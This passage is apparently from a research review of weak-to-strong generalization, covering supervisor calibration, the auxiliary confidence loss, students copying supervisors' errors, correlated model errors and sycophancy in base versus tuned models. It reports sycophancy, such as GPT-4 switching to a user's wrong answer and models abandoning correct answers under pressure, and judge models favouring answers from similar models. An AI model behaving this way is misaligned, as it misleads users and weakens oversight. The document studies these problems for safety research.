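*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses τ without correct answers, using the base version of the model as a reference. Where the two versions process a question similarly, the method matches the Instruct model's probabilities to those of the base model. Where they diverge, it matches how their predictions develop from layer to layer. ECE fell from 0.108 to 0.029 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.167 to 0.024 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.238 to 0.052 for Gemma 3 27B. The method works only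 if the base model is available and well calibrated for the task.

Temperature scaling never changes which answer a model prefers, so it would make no difference to a student trained on hard labels. For questions with two possible answers, it also leaves the ranking of labels by confidence unchanged.

### What an overconfident supervisor does to the student

Suppose the student gives the supervisor's answer to a yes-no question a 20% chance of being right, and the supervisor is right 70% of the time. If the student treats the label as independent evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the two sets of odds:

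(0.20 / 0.80) × (0.70 / 0.30) = 0.58, which is a probability of 37%

The student should still prefer its own answer. Now suppose the supervisor makes just as many mistakes but claims to be 97% confident:

(0.20 / 0.80) × (0.97 / 0.03) = 8.1, which is a probability of 89%

The student now switches to the supervisor's answer, which still has only a 37% chance of being right. Even calibrated confidence can move the student too far toward the supervisor's answer if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, because the supervisor's label is then not independent evidence.

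Fine-tuning is also sensitive to overconfidence, even though it does not apply Bayes' rule. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each example pulls on the student's log-odds with a strength equal to the difference between the label's probability and the student's. For a student at 20%, the pull is 0.50 with a soft label of 70%, 0.77 with a soft label of 97%, and 0.80 with a hard label. An overconfident supervisor's soft labels therefore act almost like hard ones. The Bayesian method that AI agents found for Wen and colleagues estimates the supervisor's error rate separately, so it does not rely on the supervisor's reported confidence.

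Researchers have also used the supervisor's confidence to choose which labels to keep, with modest results. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70% to 80%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested a confidence-based baseline on social commonsense questions, using six students larger than their supervisors. Compared with ordinary training on weak labels, it changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +1.2 points.

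### How closely the student's calibration follows the supervisor's

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a limit on how much a student's calibration can differ from its supervisor's. For two-way questions it becomes

|student's ECE − supervisor's ECE| ≤ √(1 − e^(−d))

where d is the average KL divergence between the supervisor's predictions and the student's, a measure of disagreement that is zero when they are identical. The result covers classification where every option gets a probability above zero. It makes no assumption about how either model was post-trained.

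If a student closely copies a supervisor with an ECE of 0.264, like Mistral-Nemo Instruct, and d is 0.01, the student's ECE must be between 0.16 and 0.36, so it inherits much of the miscalibration. If the supervisor instead gives every answer 70% and the student gives it 90%, d is about 0.15, and the student's ECE could be anywhere from 0 to 0.64. A similar bound on the student's error implies that a student must disagree with its supervisor to improve much on it. More disagreement also loosens the calibration bound, which is therefore least informative when weak-to-strong generalization works best.

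The calibration bound needs a further condition to hold in every case. Suppose half of a set of yes-no questions have the answer "yes", and the supervisor always gives "yes" a 50% chance. Its ECE is 0. A student gives "yes" a 51% chance when "yes" is correct and a 49% chance when it is not. The two models barely disagree, so the bound would limit the student's ECE to about 0.014. But the student is always right with only 51% confidence, so its ECE is 0.49. This happens because the paper's definition groups predictions by their exact values, so a tiny change can split one group into two very different ones. It is safer to treat the bound as a guide to what close copying tends to do than as a guarantee.

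The experiments used small base models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. The models picked the more harmless of two replies, and the supervisors supplied soft labels for 4,000 examples. Larger students tended to have a higher ECE, and the student's ECE first fell and then rose as the supervisor grew. Yao, Yang and colleagues then trained some students for longer, so that they copied the smallest supervisors more closely. Both accuracy and ECE fell towards the supervisors' levels, and the largest GPT-2 student became less accurate than its supervisor, which scored 90.95%.

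In the longer runs, the supervisors were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.049 for Pythia and 0.042 for GPT-2. Copying them therefore improved the students' calibration, but it reduced their accuracy. No supervisor in the experiments was as overconfident as the Instruct models above. A student would plausibly inherit that overconfidence too, but this is an inference from the theory.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

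On the student's side, confidence matters most in the auxiliary confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues introduced to let a student disagree with its supervisor:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, f_w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

- f is the student's current probability that the answer is "yes", and f_w is the supervisor's soft label.
- CE is cross-entropy, which penalises the student for differing from a target.
- f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. It is 1 when f is above a threshold, which is set so that exactly half of the examples in each batch exceed it.
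- α is the weight on the student's own prediction. It rises from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The loss is equivalent to training on a blended target, (1 − α)f_w + αf̂. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the supervisor gives it 30%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 30%. In the blended target, f̂ is 1 because the student's prediction is rounded to a definite "yes". The target is therefore 65% when α is 0.5 and 82.5% when α is 0.75, so at the higher value the student becomes more confident even though the supervisor disagrees.

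In the 2023 experiments, the confidence loss raised median PGR to nearly 80% at the widest gap between supervisor and student, partly because students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Its results also depend on whether the threshold suits the data. Burns and colleagues saw negative results from confidence losses when one answer was much more common than the other and they did not correct for the imbalance.

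#### Why it could backfire

f̂ depends only on which half of the batch a prediction falls in, so making all of a student's probabilities more extreme would not change its rounded predictions. Overconfidence could still cause problems in two ways.

Post-training can make confidence a worse guide to which answers are right. Huang and colleagues tested a confidence measure based on how consistent a model's sampled answers are in meaning. Its AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for Instruct models, barely better than chance. If wrong answers rank as high in confidence as right ones, the loss reinforces both.

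Second, the weak labels have a chance to correct the student early in training, when α is small and the student's own predictions count for little. A student that assigns a wrong answer 55% probability needs only a small shift to cross a 50% threshold, while one that assigns it 97% has to move about 17 times as far in log-odds. If the student hasn't crossed the threshold by the time α reaches 0.75, its training target gives the wrong answer at least 75%, even if the supervisor gives it 0%. A model's existing overconfidence could carry over into this stage, because Burns and colleagues built the student's new output layer from the model's weights for the tokens "0" and "1".

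There is also a theoretical argument that confidence helps. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a bound of the form

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement + remainder

where the errors and the disagreement are averages over possible training runs. Their analysis for cross-entropy suggests that a student is more likely to surpass its supervisor when its predictions are less spread out. Post-training produces such predictions. However, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the disagreement exceeds the remainder, and a student that is confidently wrong could have a large remainder.

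Xu, Yao and colleagues also recommend adding reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the student's prediction and the label in the loss formula. With this loss, a 50% label has no pull on the student, but raising a label from 70% to 97% makes its pull 4.1 times as strong. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the same change makes the pull 1.5 times as strong for the student at 20% in the earlier example. Reverse cross-entropy may therefore suit an overconfident Instruct supervisor poorly, although combining it with ordinary cross-entropy improved results in the paper's experiments.

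#### Tests since 2023

Later results for the confidence loss are less impressive than the original ones. EleutherAI's gains could have been due to chance, and *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight improvement for GPT-2 students with α set to 0.2.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the loss on the base model Qwen-14B with GPT-2 as the supervisor. The table gives accuracy on three tasks converted to two-way choices. The last column shows their own selective method.

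| Task | Supervisor | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective method | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| CosmosQA (commonsense) | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss left the student worse than its supervisor. BoolQ was also the task where ordinary training had barely improved on the supervisor, so the student may have had few good predictions for the loss to reinforce. With a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, the loss raised BoolQ accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5%.

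All of these students were base models, and a limited search found no test of the confidence loss on a post-trained student. A useful experiment would be to train the base and Instruct versions of one model with and without the loss, then repeat the Instruct runs after temperature scaling the student. If overconfidence prevents early correction, scaling should help.

The selective method may suit an overconfident student better, because it checks the student's confidence against correct answers. Lang and colleagues record which questions from other datasets the student gets right, then train it to predict whether it knows an answer. During weak-to-strong training, the student learns from its own answer when this prediction is above 80%. Otherwise it learns from the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The correct answers can come from a different subject. With Qwen-1.8B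 as the supervisor, students that learned to predict their own knowledge from commonsense questions in CosmosQA reached 90.7% on SciQ, compared with 88.1% for ordinary training.

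## When students copy their supervisor's errors

A student may give the same answer as its supervisor because the answer is right or because the student has learned the supervisor's mistake. Student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer, doesn't distinguish these cases. Burns and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the questions the supervisor got right and those it got wrong, in addition to overall agreement.

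Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-no questions correctly, and two students each agree with it on 80.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees where the supervisor is right (of 70) | 68 | 56 |
| Agrees where the supervisor is wrong (of 30) | 12 | 24 |
| Total agreement | 80 | 80 |
| Correct answers | 68 + 18 = 86 | 56 + 6 = 62 |

Each student disagrees with the supervisor 20 times. Student A corrects 18 mistakes and adds 2 of its own, while student B corrects 6 and adds 14. On questions with more than two possible answers, such as chess puzzles, a student can also reject the supervisor's wrong answer and still be wrong.

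If the student agrees with the supervisor on more questions than the supervisor answers correctly, the difference is the minimum number of mistakes they share. Here, that minimum is 10. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task. The student may have made some of these mistakes without the supervisor's influence, so a good test of copying also checks how the student answered before weak training.

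### Accuracy lost during training

With unlimited data, a student given plain fine-tuning on weak labels should learn to copy its supervisor perfectly. Real students train briefly on limited data, but Burns and colleagues still saw them begin to copy their supervisors. On reward modelling, when supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had seen all the training data once. Memorising individual examples can't easily explain a fall that early, so the student was probably learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes.

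Stopping training at the best point, which requires correct labels to find, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Choosing the stopping point with weak labels captured only about a third of the gain on the language tasks. Dropout and stronger weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting, brought no significant improvement. With random noise added to the weak labels, students copied them less closely but ended up no more accurate. The auxiliary confidence loss did reduce overfitting to the weak labels on the language tasks.

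Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar sequence in a much simpler setting, where a linear convolutional network supervises a two-layer nonlinear one. When data are abundant, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but they observed that its performance can then decline if training continues too long.

Larger students in the 2023 experiments nevertheless agreed less with their supervisors, especially on questions the supervisors got wrong. This is compatible with the overfitting, because a large student can fall from its peak accuracy and still copy fewer mistakes than a small one. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. All their students were base models, so the trend may not hold for tuned ones.

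### Errors that are easy or hard to copy

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can have very different effects if one makes mistakes that the student can easily predict. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes on a GPT-4-family model's activations for science questions. The supervisors used only some of the features in those activations. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The researchers compared three kinds of error:

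- **Reproducible errors.** The student barely improved on its supervisor, and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right.
- **Random errors.** When the researchers flipped correct labels at random, with the same overall accuracy as before, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- **A mixture.** When they added random flips to a supervisor's labels, the student recovered to about that supervisor's original accuracy. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

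They then fine-tuned language models on labels with artificial errors, at the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. The wrong labels were random in one version, on the longest prompts in another, and in a third on the questions that the ceiling model answered correctly and most confidently. Results varied widely between versions. Students quickly learned the errors on long prompts, whereas with random errors their accuracy often improved throughout training. With errors from a real small model, students typically improved for a while and then overfit.

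In the most extreme version, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt and asking for the student's view. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the confidence loss it was only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. This copying came from training that rewarded it on every example, unlike a chat model's existing deference to a stated opinion.

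These results raise concerns about human supervisors, whose mistakes are often systematic. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, for example, a student can learn that preference as easily as it learned the errors on long prompts. Averaging over more ratings would not remove the preference.

### Why a student can correct its labels

Suppose a supervisor mislabels one film review but gives the right label to most paraphrases of it. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't learn the wrong label without also getting the paraphrases wrong, so it fits the data better by correcting the mistake. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this idea into a bound on the student's error. It needs two assumptions:

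- **Robustness.** The student gives most examples the same answer as their neighbours, such as paraphrases.
- **Expansion.** Correctly labelled examples have enough mislabelled neighbours. Take any large set of correctly labelled examples that the student also gets right. If it contains a share s of all the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include more than c × s of the mislabelled ones.

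In the version for highly robust students, the bound for each class of examples is

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × N

where D is how often the student disagrees with the weak labels, α is the share of weak labels that are wrong, and N is the share of examples on which the student is not robust. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 15% of them, and it lacks robustness on 1% of examples. If c is 0.8, its error is at most 11.7%, well below the supervisor's 20%. If c is 0.2, the limit is 29.7%, so the theory doesn't guarantee any correction.

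The assumptions fail when the student can represent the supervisor's rule directly. In one of the paper's examples, the rule marks a review as positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words and reproduce every label, including the wrong ones.

The researchers also trained a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model, using labels that a similar rule gave to real film reviews. The rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, and the student's error on them was at most 4% across five runs. Among positive reviews, the rule mislabelled 33% and the student's error reached 35%. Estimated expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. This fits the theory, but two classes in one dataset are a small test.

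The theory applies to any student that meets the conditions, however it was trained. Instruction tuning could plausibly help by making a model answer paraphrased questions more consistently, but Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan did not test this.

#### Which errors pass through the student

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a restricted kind of student, such as a linear layer on a frozen network. They divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the simplest case,

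student's squared error = A + the part of the supervisor's squared error that the student can represent

where A is the squared error the student would have even with correct labels. The student improves on its supervisor if the part it can't represent is larger than A. In one example, supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, yet the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

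A student's answers alone may not show whether it has corrected its supervisor or added mistakes. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, weak labels and student predictions but different correct answers. Training lowers the squared error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. An experimenter can't distinguish the two with any amount of unlabelled data, and so needs some correct labels or other knowledge about the task. Their results don't cover fine-tuning a whole language model, which is not linear in the labels.

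### What happens with a much stronger student

According to Li and Cai, a student that could represent everything would inherit all of its supervisor's error. A November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating the student as a Bayesian reasoner. It compares the student to a reader of a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot predict the typos and learns mostly the intended text. A much more capable reader could also learn how the typos arise.

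An invented example shows how quickly a student could start copying. Suppose the student assigns probabilities to two explanations for the weak labels: they match the truth except for random errors 20% of the time, or they follow the supervisor's exact rule, which predicts 99% of them. If the labels do follow that rule, each one raises the odds of the second explanation by a factor of about 1.6 on average. A student that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth would switch to the rule after about 14 labels, and one that starts at a million to one would switch after about 28. A strong prior therefore barely delays copying, though the student can make this switch only if it can represent the supervisor's rule.

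A student may need to be much stronger than its supervisor to imitate it exactly. The post compares this to emulating an old games console, which takes far more computing power than the console had. This could explain why copying was limited in 2023, but copying could still be a problem for later models. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer mistakes, but their datasets and the gaps between their students and supervisors may have been too small for the effect to appear.

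The post argues that pretraining a student on a lot of its supervisor's text also makes the supervisor easier to imitate. Recent base models were probably trained on far more chatbot text than those of 2023, so they may be better at imitating a chat supervisor, but this is an inference.

To limit copying, the post proposes treating each weak label as soft evidence, for instance by doubling the odds of a claim instead of accepting it as certain. That alone would only slow the copying, so the labels' total influence must also have a limit. If the first label multiplies the odds by 2, the next by √2, the next by the fourth root of 2 and so on, the combined factor never exceeds 4. The post presents this proposal as a theoretical target with incomplete formal details.

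*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) addresses the broader problem in a mathematical framework where both the student's original training and the weak labels are biased. There, combining the two generally doesn't converge on the correct answer, however much data there is.

### Predicting gains from shared mistakes

If copying depends on how the two models' errors relate, similarity between them before training should help predict the outcome. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures similarity with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

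CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right on 80% of yes-no questions would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure uses each model's probabilities for every option instead of only its chosen answer.

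The paper's weak-to-strong experiment paired each of four base supervisors (about 1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three base students (7 to 9 billion). The students trained on 15 tasks with the confidence loss. Gain, the student's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels minus its accuracy before, was larger when the two models were less similar (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). After controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation in gain.

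Two details limit what this result can predict. Similarity varied mostly by task and little between pairs of models, so the 180 runs provide less evidence than 180 independent runs would. The researchers also removed three other supervisors because weak training had made students less accurate on some tasks. Those supervisors were less accurate than the students had been before weak training, and a capable tuned student is likely to have a supervisor like that.

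The table, from the same experiment, shows more clearly which mistakes students copy. It divides new test questions by whether the supervisor answered correctly and whether the same student model did when trained on correct labels instead.

| Supervisor | Student trained on correct labels | Accuracy of student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | About 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 71.9% |
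| Right | Wrong | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | About 12% |

On new questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student could have learned to answer correctly, the student made the same mistake 28% of the time. On its training examples, it did so about 44% of the time. The student therefore copied many individual labels without carrying those mistakes over to new questions.

Shared mistakes also matter when the supervisor is a prompted judge. The researchers had nine Instruct models mark free-form answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice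 version (51% against 41%). A student trained on such judgments could be rewarded for mistakes it shares with its judge, though the researchers did not train any students this way.

### Whether post-training makes mistakes more alike

Developers often use similar instruction data, which could lead their models to make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike* offers some evidence for this. Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, more capable models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models than for base models.

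A smaller comparison used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers. Falcon3 Mamba has a different architecture from the others.

| Pair | CAPA, base versions | CAPA, Instruct versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

The paper suggests shared instruction data as a likely explanation but does not test it.

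Overconfidence could also explain some of the increase, because CAPA depends on the probabilities models give to each option. Suppose two models choose the same option on every four-way question and are right half the time. Their similarity is 1 if each gives its choice a probability of 100%, but only 0.04 if each gives its choice 40% and every other option 20%. The researchers noticed that the Instruct models in their leaderboard data were overconfident, while the base models were calibrated. Repeating the comparison with only the chosen answers would show how much of the difference comes from confidence.

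*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. This is consistent with shared post-training data causing shared errors, but models from the same developer often share pretraining data too.

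A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that isolates the effect of post-training data on how similar models' errors are. A direct test would fine-tune two different base models on either the same instruction data or different data, then compare their wrong answers. If shared data makes errors more alike, a supervisor and student with the same post-training would be a poor pairing, even if each is more accurate than its base version.

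### Students that can predict human mistakes

Burns and colleagues thought imitation would be a bigger threat for future models than for those in their experiments. Their students had not been pretrained to predict the outputs of small language models, whereas a future model supervised by people will have read vast amounts of human writing. It may already represent what a person would say, including that person's errors. They call this difference between their experiments and real oversight "imitation saliency". If this difference matters, their results are too optimistic. PGR was near zero when students could read the weak label in the prompt, which shows how bad the outcome could be.

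Even a base model may be able to predict people's mistakes, since its pretraining data are full of them. Preference training could strengthen this ability, because reward models and DPO both fit people's choices between answers. If raters consistently prefer answers with a certain mistake, a model trained either way should learn to favour it. This follows from the training objectives, but it does not show that a preference-trained model predicts people's mistakes better in general.

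The evidence on predicting people is mixed. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions by people in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The probabilities that the base model gave to the possible choices correlated better with what people did in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When both versions received the same prompt format, base models still predicted better about five times as often as post-trained models, so the format doesn't explain the result.

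Post-trained models predicted simpler decisions better than base models did. They won comparisons 4.1 times as often on one-shot games and 2.2 times as often on choices between lotteries, and they had the advantage in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions towards what people should do. In the one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution, and that solution correlated with human choices at 0.62.

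These results don't settle whether post-trained models would copy raters' errors more than base models do. Rating a reply is usually a single decision with no opponent, so it resembles the simple tasks on which post-trained models predicted people better. But a model biased towards ideal behaviour might predict raters' correct judgments well but their mistakes badly, which would help it avoid copying those mistakes. Most of the post-trained models had been through both instruction and preference training, so the study can't separate their effects. It also measured predictions of players' choices and did not train any model on human labels.

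A more direct test would be to collect human ratings on questions with known answers, then measure how well the base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions of one model predict the wrong ratings. Training each version on those ratings would show whether the version that best predicts human mistakes also copies them most.

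## Sycophancy and how it differs from copying errors

Sycophancy and error imitation can lead to the same wrong answer, but they have different causes. A sycophantic model shifts its answer towards a view stated in the prompt. A student that has learned its supervisor's mistakes gives the wrong answer even when the prompt contains no such view.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) give a simple example of sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and it correctly answered hydrogen. When they added that they thought it was nitrogen but weren't sure, GPT-4 agreed with them. A student could also learn to answer "nitrogen" from a weak supervisor that often makes this mistake, and it would then give that answer even to users who hadn't suggested it. An experimenter can tell the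 two apart by removing the opinion from the prompt, which should eliminate the sycophantic mistake but not the learned one.

Sycophancy and copying errors can overlap when training prompts identify the labeller. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), models learn to imitate individual annotators who judge whether one sentence follows from another. The prompt gives the model an annotator's number and tells it to follow that person's "specific language style and reasoning habits". If annotator 3 tends to make a certain mistake, the model can learn it from the labels but produce it only when the prompt identifies annotator 3. In another version, each annotator has a separate set of added weights and the prompt contains no number, so any such mistake would be part of the model's default behavior.

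A weak-to-strong experiment that named the supervisor in its prompts would have the same ambiguity. The student might learn to predict the supervisor's answers while still being able to answer correctly.

### The dispute about base models

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with questions in which a user describes their background and opinions, then asks which of two positions is better. Large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither added nor removed this tendency. This was surprising because the usual explanation for sycophancy is that models learn it from human approval. In 2023, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran one of these tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only some of the later tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

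Testing newer base models can't easily settle the dispute, because their training data may contain a lot of chatbot text. A base model could learn from that text that assistants agree with people, even if preference training originally made those assistants agreeable. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2022 test on three newer base models, which agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

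In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) found evidence that training data can produce sycophancy before post-training. They gave models a first verdict on a moral question, then measured how much more often the models abandoned it after a user disagreed than after a neutral remark. For Olmo 3 7B, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. However, Apertus v1 8B had instruction-style text in its pretraining data and still yielded little to disagreement until supervised fine-tuning.

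Qwen2.5 may be another case. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared the base and Instruct versions of five models on seven kinds of misleading cue. For four of the models, the base version switched to the suggested wrong answer in at most 4% as many cases as the Instruct version. The Qwen2.5 base model switched in about 1.5 times as many cases as its Instruct version. Its developers had used Instruct models to filter some of its pretraining data and write some of the rest, but Gupta and colleagues could not test whether this caused the difference. They report counts instead of rates, so a base model that answered fewer neutral questions correctly would have had fewer chances to switch.

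Part of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing between adopting an answer suggested in the prompt and abandoning an answer when the user objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 checkpoints with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When a claim appeared in the prompt before the question, every base model shifted towards the suggested answer, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user merely objected to an answer the model had already given, base models mostly kept it. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base version did.

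The result for objections is less settled than for claims. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that base models abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers after pushback. In their tests, the user gave reasons and citations, and the model answered in free text. Yao, Parihar and colleagues instead used an objection without reasons and read the model's answer from a single letter. A base model may resist an objection that gives no argument but still follow a convincing text.

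### Base and tuned models under pressure

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) is the broadest comparison of base and tuned models. The researchers tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, under 13 kinds of pressure. The models chose between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The researchers kept only questions where a model preferred the correct answer without pressure and had produced it at least once in 20 free-form attempts.

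Eight kinds of pressure favored the wrong answer. The table gives the share of answers that changed from right to wrong, averaged over all models.

| Pressure towards the wrong answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses it | 55% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
| Most people endorse it | 21% |
| The user believes it, at four levels from "very unsure" to "very sure" | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
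| The user offers money for it | 33% |

The other five were controls. In four, the user claimed to be a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor. In the fifth, the user offered a reward without naming an answer. All five flipped fewer than 1% of answers, so social context had little effect unless someone endorsed a wrong answer.

#### Truth margin and sensitivity

A flip rate combines how strongly a model prefers the truth with how far pressure moves it. De Marez and colleagues call the first of these the truth margin:

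truth margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Sensitivity is how much the margin changes under pressure. The answer flips when the margin shifts towards the wrong answer by more than its original size.

Suppose a model has a margin of 2, so it gives the correct answer 88% of the probability shared by the two options. Pressure that lowers the margin by 3 leaves it at −1, and the model switches to the wrong answer. The same pressure lowers another model's margin from 5 to 2, so that model still answers correctly. The second model looks less sycophantic, although the pressure lowered both margins by the same amount.

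To isolate the effect of tuning, the researchers compared 23 pairs of base and tuned models on questions where both models in a pair favored the correct answer. The tuned versions flipped on 16.3% of these questions and the base versions on 23.3%. Above 7 billion parameters, tuning consistently reduced the worst-case flip rate, measured under the pressure that worked best on each model. Below that size, tuning helped some pairs, typically lowering this rate by 9 percentage points, but hurt others, typically raising it by 42.

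The 7-point average reduction therefore does not establish a general effect of tuning. It holds up when the researchers resample the questions, but not when they treat the 23 pairs as the sample. The matched comparison also covers only 87 distinct questions.

The benefit came from a larger truth margin, meaning the tuned models were much more confident in the right answer. Tuning raised the median margin by 10.75 log-odds units, while pressure moved the tuned models 2.67 units further than the base models. The tuned models' margins were also about four times as spread out. After the researchers adjusted for this spread, the gain in margin remained, but the tuned and base models showed no clear difference in sensitivity to pressure.

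The larger margin helped most when the user stated a belief, where flips fell by 9.1 points. They fell by 6.3 points for endorsements by other people and by only 0.7 points for bribery. With bribery, the tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had flipped, but flipped 301 that the base models had kept.

Confidence protects a model less well when a user challenges its answer in conversation. Yao, Parihar and colleagues put the same sentence, "I think the answer is X", either before the question or in a reply to the model's correct answer. Post-trained models switched to the wrong answer in 12% to 52% of cases when the sentence came before the question, and in 61% to 100% when it came as a reply. Several switched almost as often on their most confident answers as on their least confident ones. De Marez and colleagues did not test replies, so their result does not show that large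 tuned models resist pressure in general.

#### A possible cost of better calibration

Developers may want to correct the overconfidence that post-training often causes. De Marez and colleagues warn that reducing confidence could also reduce the truth margin that protects a model from pressure, but they did not test this.

The risk depends on the method. Temperature scaling shrinks the margin and the push by the same factor. If a model favors the correct answer by a margin of 5, a push of 3 toward the wrong answer lowers that margin to 2. Dividing by 2.5 reduces the margin to 2 without the push and 0.8 with it, so the model still prefers the correct answer. But if developers sample an answer instead of taking the most likely one, the chance of a wrong answer under pressure rises from 12% to 31%. Training that lowered the margin from 5 to 2 without reducing the push would do more harm, because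 the push of 3 would exceed the margin and flip the preferred answer.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues point out that a large margin protects a model's wrong answers from correction as well as its right answers from bad suggestions. A student with large margins in a weak-to-strong experiment could therefore resist correct labels along with incorrect ones.

### How reward training can amplify agreement

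Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training on human preferences could make a model agree more often. The formula behind DPO also describes the ideal result of RLHF, and it can be rearranged as

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(s × reward)

The optimization strength s is the reciprocal of the penalty β. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common if agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers.

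Suppose a user states a false belief, and 40% of the model's answers agree with it. Agreeing answers get one more unit of reward than corrections, and s is 1. The new share of agreeing answers is

0.4e / (0.4e + 0.6) = 0.64

so agreement rises from 40% to 64%. With s at 3 it would rise to 93%. If corrections had the extra unit instead, agreement would fall to 20% with s at 1.

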